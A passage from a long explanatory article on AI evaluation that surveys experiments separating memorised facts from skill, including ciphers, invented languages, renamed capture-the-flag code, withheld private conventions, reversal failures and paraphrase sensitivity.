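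The model scored so high on most of the tasks that there was little room for a difference to show, so the researchers made two of them harder. When the model sorted words that all began with the letter *i*, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse alphabetical order. When it decoded less likely sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. The model still had trouble with unlikely answers in general, and its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

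The model formed acronyms from second letters almost as accurately as from first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it used far more tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher, but not on the rare versions of the other three tasks. This difference would not show up in an evaluation's scores if the token limit were generous, but under a tight limit the model would run out of tokens and fail some questions.

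*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested two later reasoning models on the same cipher. QwQ-32B still failed when the hidden text consisted of nonsense words. DeepSeek-R1 decoded such messages correctly, though its output often expressed doubt about the answer because the result made no sense in English. But it failed all five attempts to encode one text with a shift of three, despite correct intermediate steps. Five attempts at one query are thin evidence, but unfamiliarity with the shift can hardly explain the failure, since three is the best-known shift.

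There is also some evidence that models can carry out the rare versions if told how. An earlier study, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), used single-word decoding to separate memorisation from step-by-step reasoning. According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), that study found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of one, three and 13 and worse on the others. *Strategy-Induct* tests a method that generates general instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. This helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, while GPT-4o got worse because it kept confusing the positions of *s* and *t*.

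The models named in these repetitions date from 2024 and early 2025. The results show that the effect can shrink greatly and can persist on harder items and in longer answers, but they are weak evidence of its size in the strongest models of late 2026.

### Disguised and invented languages

Linguistics olympiads set puzzles that seem well suited to testing reasoning. A puzzle gives sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and the solver works out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. A model that has already learned something about the language can skip part of that work. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Korgul and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by replacing the letters of each language according to rules written for the puzzle, which kept the patterns a solver needs.

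Models generally scored lower on the disguised puzzles, and their scores varied between different disguises of the same puzzle. Every disguise requires the same reasoning, so this variation makes it harder to credit the models with having worked out the grammar.

Inventing a language for the experiment goes further, since no model can have learned it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages to five model set-ups to test the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns from their training data. They gave no example outputs and collected 50 responses for each set of rules. They also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

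One experiment used pairs of letters that rarely occur together in English. In one condition, the models had to write an ordinary English story after a prompt that listed the pairs. In another, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and the models had to write a story in that language. The rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's English stories and 57% in its stories in the new language. For OLMo, an open model, the figures were 0.6% and 71%. Both prompts contained the same pairs, so these two models were doing more than echoing unusual text. Llama, which had no training in following instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

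The translation tasks were harder and had answer keys. One used a language written in letters, with about 15 rules on vocabulary, tense, word order and other matters. All the models came closer to the correct answers than random strings did, and Qwen with its reasoning mode on did best. The other used a language written mainly in digits and punctuation marks, with about 17 rules. Median similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama.

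Qwen occasionally produced exact matches, which is good evidence that a model can apply unfamiliar rules without having memorised the answer. The collapse of the other models is harder to interpret because the second task has both more rules and stranger symbols than the first. Neither task has a counterpart in a familiar language, so the study can show what models do without a remembered answer, but not how much remembering one would have helped.

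### Renaming the code in security tasks

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) found in *Capture the Flags* that models did almost no worse when familiar names disappeared, although the results so far might suggest otherwise. They took 16 capture-the-flag tasks written in Python from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode, and produced 24 versions of each, including the original. Every version behaves exactly like the original program, so the same method of attack still works, which the researchers confirmed with the reference solutions.

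They ran 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, five times on each version. Each figure below is based on 1,040 runs.

| Change to the program | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions inserted | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions inserted | 94.3% |
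| Redundant loops inserted | 88.5% |
| All four insertions combined | 64.0% |
| Renaming plus all four insertions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation software applied | 28.4% |

The new names were programming terms or random strings in various languages, and the models weren't confused by them and didn't use noticeably more commands. The combined insertions had a much larger effect. Models used almost twice as many commands as on the originals and relied heavily on search tools to find the relevant lines. The obfuscation software, which encrypts text in the program and compresses the code, reduced performance the most. Models that coped with it usually recognised the type of compression and wrote a script to undo it.

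Each run had a budget of 200,000 tokens. Running out of tokens caused 97.9% of failures, and submitting the wrong flag three times caused only 1.1%. So the altered programs mostly made the models work longer.

This is serious counterevidence to the other experiments, and it covers more recent models than most of them. But Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that earlier models could already solve. At 98%, familiar names can't raise the score much, as with o1-preview on the easier ciphers. Renaming seems to matter more on the harder versions. It lowered the score by 0.7 percentage points by itself, 7.3 when the program also contained redundant loops, and 8.3 when it contained all four insertions. The confidence intervals for the last two comparisons touch or overlap, so the differences are only suggestive. They also may not involve memory, because meaningful names make a cluttered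 program easier to search.

A more basic limitation is that renaming may leave the relevant fact in place. Renaming every variable in a script that logs in to the device from the earlier example would not change the factory password, so a model that didn't know the password would still be locked out. Similarly, one of the 16 tasks is solved by replacing the Python command that runs a piece of text with the command that prints it. The solver would still need to know what those two commands do if the program's own variables were renamed.

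The flag presumably survives too, since every version of the program does the same thing. A model that had memorised it from a published solution could therefore submit it whatever the code looked like. The results suggest that models did not usually succeed this way. Three of the 16 tasks require little more than running the program, and nearly all the models solved them in every version. If we assume that every run on those three tasks succeeded, the models succeeded in only about 12% of runs on the other 13 after obfuscation. Models that could recite the flags should have done much better. Some models may still have memorised a flag but recall it only when they can read the familiar code. Comparing old competitions with live ones would test this more directly.

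Honarvar and colleagues wanted to know whether success depends on surface cues such as recognisable names, and renaming is a reasonable test of that. But an evaluator who suspects a task depends on a particular fact has to change that fact, whether it is the password, the flag or the convention the solver must know.

### When the replacement makes the task harder

The opposite mistake is to treat every drop in score as a sign of recall. The combined insertions in the security tasks lowered the success rate by 34 points without changing any fact the solution requires. If the researchers had described these versions only as "unfamiliar", a reader could easily have concluded that the models had memorised the originals.

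Replacing a fact can also make a task harder in less obvious ways. Models read text as tokens, and an invented word may split into more tokens than a common one. In the constructed-language study, the rules that were hardest for models were roughly those whose example answers split into the most tokens, although Zimmerman and colleagues call this a crude, preliminary comparison. Arithmetic in base nine requires carrying at nine instead of ten, which takes practice, so even a person who fully understands the rule may be slower and make more mistakes.

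Researchers can check for some of these problems. McCoy and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could spell 1,000 words before attributing its errors on ciphers to the ciphers being unfamiliar. It scored 99.9%, so the errors did not come from an inability to identify the letters. Wu and colleagues asked separate, simpler questions to check whether a model had understood a changed assumption. SynthWorlds has a similar check in the condition that supplies the right documents. If invented names had made the questions harder to reason about, the models should have done worse in the invented world even with those documents, but they did slightly better. The navigation task has no equivalent check, so part of the gap there could come from the strangeness of the names.

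It also helps to use several replacements, some more common than others. McCoy and colleagues did this with Pig Latin, a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds a syllable. People disagree about which syllable to add to words that begin with a vowel. In a large collection of web text, they found 68 mentions of the version with "-way", 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay" and eight with "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy at converting English into these versions fell with their frequency, from 42% to 23%. The versions treat most words identically and are about equally complicated, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the decline. When GPT-4 converted the text back into English, its accuracy did not differ significantly between versions, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

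## Experiments that supply or withhold the fact

Other experiments resemble the supplied condition of the three-condition estimate. They give the model a fact in some runs and withhold the same fact in others.

### A separate document of private conventions

Tian and colleagues used this approach in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, whose fifteen tasks deliberately leave out private conventions. A separate document of a few kilobytes supplies these conventions, along with reference tables and small utility functions, but never a script that solves the whole task.

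In one task, the agent calculates a manufactured product's cost from the prices of its parts. The document sets an overhead of 12% at every level of assembly, so a part worth 100 that passes through two levels comes to 125.44, not 112. A part with no listed price counts as 0.00, and a circular reference, where a component contains itself, counts as −1.00. These choices appear in neither the instruction nor the data, so a skilled accountant could do all the sums and still get the wrong total.

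Some documents also contain algorithms that are hard to write by hand, such as one that measures how central each author is in a network of co-authors. A capable agent could work out such an algorithm itself, so withholding it makes a task harder but not necessarily impossible.

The instructions are byte-for-byte identical whether or not the agent gets the document. They refer only to "the established in-house specification" and tell the agent to apply common conventions if it has no such specification. An agent that notices it lacks the specification should then submit a definite answer that the scorer can check, whereas it might otherwise stop and report that it couldn't finish.

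A leak audit then searches the instructions and data for the private values and for any mention of the document. If the 12% rate appeared in a sample file, for example, an agent could find it and the experiment would understate how much the task depends on the document. Scripts for this audit exist for only nine of the fifteen tasks, and a text search can miss a paraphrase. The results are some evidence against a useful leak, since one should have produced at least an occasional pass without the document.

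There were no such passes. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had five runs at each task in each condition. With the document, it passed 51 of 75 runs. It passed every run on eight tasks, two to four runs on each of another four, and none on the remaining three. Those three tasks can't be used to tell whether the agent needed the document, because something else was enough to stop it. A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed 17 of 75 runs with the document in a different harness, OpenCode.

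Tian and colleagues kept a task only if Opus passed at least three of its five runs with the document and none without it, and Qwen passed no more than two with it. Seven tasks qualified. The limit on Qwen's score is meant to exclude tasks that are already easy for a second system, and does not test whether a task depends on the document. It excluded three tasks on which Opus had passed all five runs with the document and none without it, the clearest result the experiment could give.

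### How much five runs can show

Tian and colleagues report Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion estimated from few trials. For zero passes in five runs, the 95% interval is 0 to 0.43. An agent that could pass a task 20% of the time without the document would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

For five passes in five runs, the interval is 0.57 to 1, which doesn't overlap with the interval for zero passes. For four passes, the interval starts at 0.38 and does overlap with it. Five runs were therefore enough to detect a large difference on the eight tasks that Opus always passed with the document, but not enough to establish that the document is strictly necessary for any one of them.

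The fifteen tasks together give stronger evidence. If the average chance of passing without the document were 5%, and the runs were independent, the chance that all 75 would fail would be at most 2%. The true average is probably below 5%, although a leak in a single task could still go unnoticed.

One different outcome changes a task's pass rate by 20 percentage points, which can change whether the task qualifies. A task on auditing software dependencies qualified with three passes for Opus and two for Qwen, but one fewer pass for Opus or one more for Qwen would have excluded it.

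### Whether the content of the document matters

A document might help for reasons unrelated to its facts, for instance by making the agent more careful. To check this, Tian and colleagues gave Opus an altered document for the product-cost task, with almost the same length and structure as the correct one. They raised the overhead to 15%, replaced the rule for missing prices with an average of related parts' prices, and changed the value for circular references to 0.00. Opus passed none of five runs with the altered document and all five with the correct one.

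This suggests that the correct values mattered and that extra text alone was not enough. It does not show that Opus followed the wrong values, because ignoring the document would also have led to failure. Adding a missing fact to a task carries a similar risk. An outdated password in the prompt, like a missing one, could produce a score of zero without any sign of the cause.

On another task, about indexing publications, Tian and colleagues cut the document from 4,379 bytes to 1,078 by removing explanations and worked examples, leaving a short list of rules. Opus passed all five runs with either version and none without a document.

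### Knowing the conventions and still failing

Tian and colleagues tested whether Qwen's low score came from failing to understand or remember the conventions. They used the product-cost task and a task on scoring the risk of contract clauses, both of which Qwen had failed in all five runs. They removed the tools and files and put everything into an ordinary conversation. Qwen first had to restate the private conventions, four for the product-cost task and six for the contract task. It then received the instruction and the data and had to give the final answer.

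Qwen recited every convention correctly and solved the task in all 20 conversations, ten on each of two tasks. So neither missing knowledge nor an inability to do the calculations explains its failures in the full harness. Tian and colleagues suspect it had trouble with some combination of using tools, finding files and producing the required output format.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The Wilson interval for ten passes in ten starts at 0.72, far above the upper limit of 0.43 for zero in five. But the conversations were easier in several ways. The model already had the data, the contract task used only five contracts, and reciting the rules may have helped Qwen apply them.

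The same problem could affect the device task. A model that struggles with the harness's command tool will fail even when the prompt contains the login. Its score with the login supplied would then reflect how well it works in that harness more than its skill in administering devices.

### What private facts leave out

These experiments validate a method for detecting dependence, but they don't measure how often existing benchmarks depend on memorised facts. No model could have learned the 12% overhead rate in training, so the chance of recall in the earlier formula is zero by design. The tasks also aren't a random sample, because their makers designed them to depend on the document.

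A model that always recalls a public fact, such as the factory login, would pass equally often whether or not the evaluator supplied it. Only changing the login would reveal that the model depends on having memorised it. The evaluator also has to suspect that a particular fact matters before supplying it, whereas Tian and colleagues knew what was missing because they had removed it.

### When the information merely helps

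Three other benchmarks compare conditions with more and less information, but models can solve some tasks in each without the extra help. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents that guide a simulated user through phone repairs. *SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests models on programming problems from scientific research, with and without background notes written by scientists. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents "Skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material for a type of work.

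| Information supplied | Model | Pass rate without | Pass rate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conventions | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 68.0% |
| More detailed policy (τ²-bench) | GPT-4.1 | 34.2% | 51.8% |
| More detailed policy (τ²-bench) | o4-mini | 42.1% | 59.4% |
| Background notes (SciCode, single steps) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| Background notes (SciCode, whole problems) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.6% | 12.3% |
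| Skills (SkillsBench) | average of 18 set-ups | 33.9% | 50.5% |

The experiments use different models, tasks and harnesses, so the sizes of their gains are only roughly comparable. The private-convention tasks are also not fully independent of SkillsBench, because at least four of the fifteen came from SkillsBench material.

In the τ²-bench comparison, the agent had a policy document in both conditions, so the comparison is not strictly between supplying the fact and withholding it. Barres and colleagues replaced the original document with one that gave more detail on the steps for each type of problem, and they write that this "slightly improves" performance. The figures in the table come from Tian and colleagues, who used the benchmark's official results for 114 tasks with four runs each. These results show a gain of about 17 points for both models, which seems more than slight.

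Tian and colleagues also calculate that the detailed policy "rescues" 53% of the tasks GPT-4.1 had never solved and 57% of those for o4-mini. Some of these rescues are probably luck. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task will fail four times in a row about a quarter of the time, and it might well have solved the task in a new set of runs under the old policy.

In another condition, Barres and colleagues gave the agent the exact sequence of actions that would solve the problem. Adding the detailed policy to that sequence lowered both models' scores, perhaps because the agent already had what it needed and the extra instructions confused it.

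SciCode is closer to the device task, because a model may have learned much of the relevant science in training. The prompt without notes included an instruction to recall useful knowledge. All ten models still did better with the notes, by between 4.5 and 10.8 points on single steps. On whole problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved five more out of 65 with the notes.

The notes supply reasoning steps as well as facts, so missing knowledge may not account for the whole gain. The models are also old, and *SciCode-Verified* (2026) argues that defects in the benchmark made models look worse at scientific programming than they were. If a faulty test rejects correct code, the model fails with or without the notes, so such defects could hide part of the gain.

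### Skills and the harness

SkillsBench is the largest of the three, with 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Li and colleagues ran each task three times with Skills and three times without. They rejected any Skill that contained the expected output or other details specific to one task. Every combination's average score was higher with Skills, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Li and colleagues discarded candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, which probably raised the average gain of 16.6 points. The average is therefore not an estimate of how much information agents lack in general. Results also varied widely between tasks. The pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4% on one task but fell on 13 others, by up to 7.4 points. In some of these 13, the Skill prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure or replaced a better approach the agent would have taken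 by default.

Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points). Li and colleagues attribute such differences to specialised procedures being rarer in training data. That explanation would fit the idea that supplied information helps most where recall is weakest. But they did not measure what the training data contained, and each field has only 5 to 16 tasks.

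As with Qwen, the harness affected how well the model used the information it received. Without Skills, Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in two harnesses, 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With Skills, it scored 61.2% and 53.1%. An evaluator would therefore have estimated the benefit of supplying the missing information at 18.2 percentage points if they tested only in Claude Code, and 11.0 if they tested only in OpenHands.

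Li and colleagues also had three agent set-ups write their own Skills before attempting the tasks. The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no Skills. Some never found the Skills they had written, and some wrote confident but wrong instructions. Writing the Skills also took effort away from solving the tasks, so this was not a clean test of recall.

Two later papers bear on how far these figures generalise. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that results reported on the 85-, 86- and 87-task versions of SkillsBench are not directly comparable. According to *SkillBuffBench* (2026), almost all the evidence on Skills comes from cases where someone had already picked the right Skill for the task. It adds a condition in which the agent has to choose from an installed library.

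### When the fact is also a hint

Supplied information is much more likely to act as a hint when it comes as Skills than when it is a single password. On the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that the useful content included ready-made scripts, suitable data sources and the file formats the scorer required, which leave the agent much less to work out. They also note that Skills make the prompt longer, and that separating the effect of length from that of content would require controls such as irrelevant text of the same length.

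In the device task, an evaluator could check for this effect by adding a condition with a prompt that mentions the need for a factory login but does not give it. If this raised the pass rate as much as supplying the login did, the model could probably recall the login but did not use it without the hint. If only supplying the login helped, the model probably could not recall it.

### Signs of recall inside the model

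Researchers can also look for recall in a model's internal activity. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 16 openly available models on 24 benchmarks. It classified each benchmark by whether most of its questions mainly require recalling facts or reasoning, and examined the internal activity of a few of the models in detail.

Among other methods, Wang and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the correct option from the model's internal state before the model answers. On two knowledge benchmarks, the probe became more accurate in the later layers of all three models tested. On two reasoning benchmarks, it did little better in two of the models than always choosing the most common answer. But in the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe beat that baseline by 0.18 on one reasoning benchmark, close to the 0.22 on one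 of the knowledge benchmarks. The researchers claim only an association, and a probe of this kind cannot identify which fact a question depends on.

Wang and colleagues came closest to withholding a fact when they removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and made "none of the above" the right answer. Across six models, two benchmarks and two styles of prompt, this significantly changed accuracy in all 24 comparisons, with a median drop of 35 percentage points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only about one point. They conclude that the models rely partly on seeing the correct option. Memory is one possible reason, but rejecting every option may also be harder than picking one, even for a model that reasons its way to the answer.

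Prompting the 16 models to reason step by step raised the average reasoning score for 14 of them but barely changed the typical knowledge score. One would expect this if extra reasoning cannot replace a missing fact, though the models were fairly small and date from 2024 and 2025.

The internal measurements were sensitive to wording. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of near-zero activity in the early layers differed between benchmarks, but adding "Answer:" to the end of every question largely reshuffled their ranking. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly on this measure, with or without the addition.

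## How recall varies with wording and model version

The chance of recall, *k* in the earlier formula, can change with the wording of the prompt, the amount of reasoning before the answer and the model version. Researchers have measured these changes by asking many models about the same facts in several ways.

### Storing a fact and recalling it

A model that answers a factual question wrongly may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures with a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig.

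One test of whether a model had stored a fact was to give it the source text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and ask it to continue. Another was to end the same text with a question. These are unusually easy conditions for producing the fact, because the model has probably seen the text in training. The recall test left out the text and used four questions. Two asked for the item that comes later in the source (where Oasis first played) and two for the item that comes earlier (who first played at the Boardwalk), with each pair asking the same thing in two phrasings.

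Each model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as stored if most of the answers to either storage question were right. It counted as recalled only if most of the answers to each of the four recall questions were right.

The 13 models ranged from the smallest Gemma 3, with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The strongest had stored 95–98% of the facts but, with reasoning switched off, failed to recall 26–34% of them (25–33% according to the paper's introduction). Facts that GPT-5.2 had stored but could not recall even with reasoning made up more than 70% of its errors, and this share was larger in stronger models. Small models failed because they had not stored the facts. The smallest Gemma 3 was missing 85% of them, compared with 23% for the version with 27 billion parameters.

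Part of the gap arises because the standard for recall is much stricter than the one for storage. A model that passed each of the four recall questions independently for 90% of facts would count as recalling only 66% of them. An evaluation task usually requires a fact only once and in one form, so the chance of recall in a task could be well above these figures.

Recall of factory logins could also be well below the measured rates, because the tested facts come from Wikipedia and factory logins usually don't. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts, respectively. An obscure device's login is probably more like the facts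 from the least visited pages, so a model may well have stored it but still fail to produce it at a login prompt.

### What reasoning adds

Reasoning before answering helped models trained to reason recover 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. With reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall only 11–12% of all facts. Reasoning helped Gemini 3 Pro more with facts from little-read pages (20.1 percentage points) than with those from popular ones (11.3).

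It is surprising that reasoning helps models recall facts such as where Oasis first played, because nobody can deduce them. The models trained to reason gave more consistent answers when they reasoned, which counts against the explanation that reasoning simply makes answers more varied, so that a right one turns up more often by luck. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored.

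*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested whether reasoning models already make full use of reasoning to recall facts. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four such models raised recall by an average of 0.8 percentage points on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Three of the models did slightly worse on mathematics problems with the cue, which fits Ma and Hewitt's view that training had already taught the models to reason well about mathematics but not about facts. The fourth, GPT-5.2, fits this view less well, because its mathematics score rose by 1.2 points, at least as much as its recall. Removing the reasoning altogether lowered recall by an average of 6.9 points.

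Training GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for correct answers to trivia questions raised its recall from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. The gain on Natural Questions suggests that the training improved access to facts the model already had, as well as adding some new ones. The model's written reasoning did not look noticeably better, but it often reached the right answer sooner. A developer could make a similar change between two versions of a model, which would make a task that depends on a fact easier without improving the model's skill at the task.

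### Facts with more than one answer

An evaluator needs the model to recall the version of the fact that applies to the task. Manufacturers sometimes change a factory password between production runs, for instance, so documents give different passwords for the same product. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested recall of facts on which sources disagree. They searched for contradictory pairs among web pages that the usual quality filters for training data would discard, and kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers. One example is Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some sources give as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August.

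The 32 models were asked the 1,094 questions without access to documents. An response counted as "complete recall" if it gave both correct answers and no wrong ones. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters achieved this on an average of 5.48% of questions. Kimi K3, the best model with more than a trillion parameters, achieved it on 52.38%.

These two figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of size, since one is an average and the other a maximum. The best small model reached 12.25%. The figures are also a poor measure of whether a model recalls the fact at all. Kimi K3 gave at least one accepted answer, and no wrong one, to 97.6% of the questions, while the small models averaged about 38%. So the largest models nearly always recall something about these obscure facts, but about half the time they give only one of the two accounts.

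Which account a model gives seems to depend on how often each one appears in the training data. Models more often gave both accounts when more documents supported the less common one. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public collection instead and claim only an association. If the same holds for a device whose password differs between two production runs, a model would tend to recall the password that most web pages mention and would be unable to log in to devices from the other run.

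Different models also recalled different facts. Taking the best response to each question from any of the 32 models raises complete recall to 81.2% and leaves no question that every model failed. Two models with similar totals may therefore differ in which facts they recall, and replacing one with the other can change the result on a single item from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

### The reversal curse

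In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this one-way recall by training GPT-3 further on invented facts, each always stated in the same order. One was that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The model gave the right name from a description like this 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. It did no better in reverse on facts learned with the name first, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, because they all kept the original order. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure affected only recall from training.

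Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. This is probably because people write about "Tom Cruise's mother" far more often than about "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son". GPT-4 might also have been trained to avoid revealing information about individuals, so they repeated the test on Llama models without such training and found the same imbalance.

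Later work supports the explanation that the order of the training text causes reversal failures. In controlled experiments on artificial facts, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models trained on both orders answered almost equally well in both directions.

Reversing a question reduces recall much less in recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when it reversed it. Reasoning cut this gap from nine points to two. When the 13 models tested only had to pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder for any of them and easier for nine. The models had evidently stored the link and could recognise it, but had more trouble producing the answer in the unfamiliar direction. A model might likewise recognise a factory password as belonging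 to a certain make but fail to produce it when given the make.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question can also change the answer even when the direction stays the same. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, trace this finding to Elazar and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that language models often answer rephrased factual questions inconsistently. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gave models each multiple-choice question in its original form and in five paraphrases, and 15–30% of the questions got at least two different answers.

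Faghih and colleagues used open-ended questions from four benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks discarded any that changed the meaning. People examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the results of the checks in 92–98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The 13 models ran with no random variation in their output, so any change in a model's answer had to come from the wording.

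Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. An average can hide these differences. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, using GPT-3.5's most common result for each question lowered its score by only 2.3 points but changed the result on 21.8% of the questions.

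Some of these changes are switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which the marking recorded separately but which don't affect a pass rate. GPT-3.5 was right on only 9.1% of the original questions and 6.8% by the most common result. Even if it never got the same question right both times, changes involving a right answer would cover only 15.9% of questions. The remaining changes, on at least 5.9% of questions, must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

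Two of the studies above found that wording had almost no effect on overall performance. Calderon and colleagues compared phrasings close to the Wikipedia text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Pan and colleagues asked eight leading models about the same facts, with the subject either named or described through clues, and complete recall differed by an average of 0.65 percentage points. However, an average can hide changes in individual answers. If a new wording turns ten passes into fails and ten fails into passes, the average stays the same although 20 results have changed. The findings are therefore compatible with those of Faghih and colleagues, whose newest models were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. For the strongest models of 2026, there is good evidence that rewording barely changes averages, but much less evidence about how it affects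 single answers.

### Skill without the facts

That some tasks need both recall and skill matters because the two do not always rise and fall together. The scores that Faghih and colleagues report for the original wordings show how far apart they can be. GSM8K and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems, and SimpleQA tests factual recall.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
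| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 94.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 94.6% | 94.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 90.8% | 90.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 44.8% | 9.1% |

The larger Qwen model matched GPT-4.1 in mathematics but answered about an eighth as many factual questions. GPT-3.5, which is years older, recalled more facts than either Qwen model but was much worse at the harder mathematics problems. Ma and Hewitt report results for an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of the far larger DeepSeek-R1. It solved 64.9% of their mathematics problems, against 90.4% for GPT-5.2, but answered only 12.7% of the trivia questions, against 90.8%.

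Both mathematics benchmarks are public and several years old, so training contamination may have raised the scores. They also test only one kind of skill. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if developers can teach a small model to reason but can't fit as many facts into it. A company that replaces a large model with a small one of equal reasoning ability should expect lower scores on tasks that need obscure facts, including tasks meant to measure something else.

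Developers can also remove facts on purpose, either by filtering documents about a dangerous subject out of the training data or by *unlearning*, which is further training meant to stop a model from producing certain information. If either method works as intended, the model loses the facts but keeps its general skills. A task that requires one of those facts would then make the model appear less skilled than it is. The storage test described above might distinguish the two methods. Filtering should leave the fact unstored, while unlearning might only block its recall, in which case a passage from the original source could still prompt the model to recall it.

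### A lost skill that was a changed default

A change in something other than skill can look like a change in skill. The best-known dispute about model versions shows this, although it did not involve a recalled fact. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, they asked each model whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to fewer than four, usually "No", and Chen and colleagues suggested that the model had stopped following the instruction to reason.

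*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical response, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model that ignores the number and says yes with probability *y* will score *y* on primes, 1 − *y* on composite numbers, and 50% on an equal mixture whatever *y* is. A model that changed its usual answer from yes to no would show the same drop from 97.6% to 2.4% on a test of only primes, without losing any ability.

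The critics tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The longer replies from March contained little arithmetic. For 19,997, GPT-4 correctly listed the possible divisors and then, without testing any, said that none divided the number. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton speculated that OpenAI's further training after March might have included fewer primes and more composites, which would have changed the model's default answer.

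The critics may have gone too far in concluding that all the versions were equally bad at the task. To prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit, they left out composites with a factor below 30, so they could not tell whether any version could spot the easier ones. A later version of the original study, which mixed primes and composites, put GPT-4 at 84% in March and 51% in June. On those figures, the March version could to some extent tell primes from composites, and the drop was real but about a third of the size first reported.

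The model's default answer of "no" determined the result of all 500 items, much as a single login can determine the result of every task on the same device. Unlike a password, the default answer is not a memorised fact, because it contains no information about any particular number.

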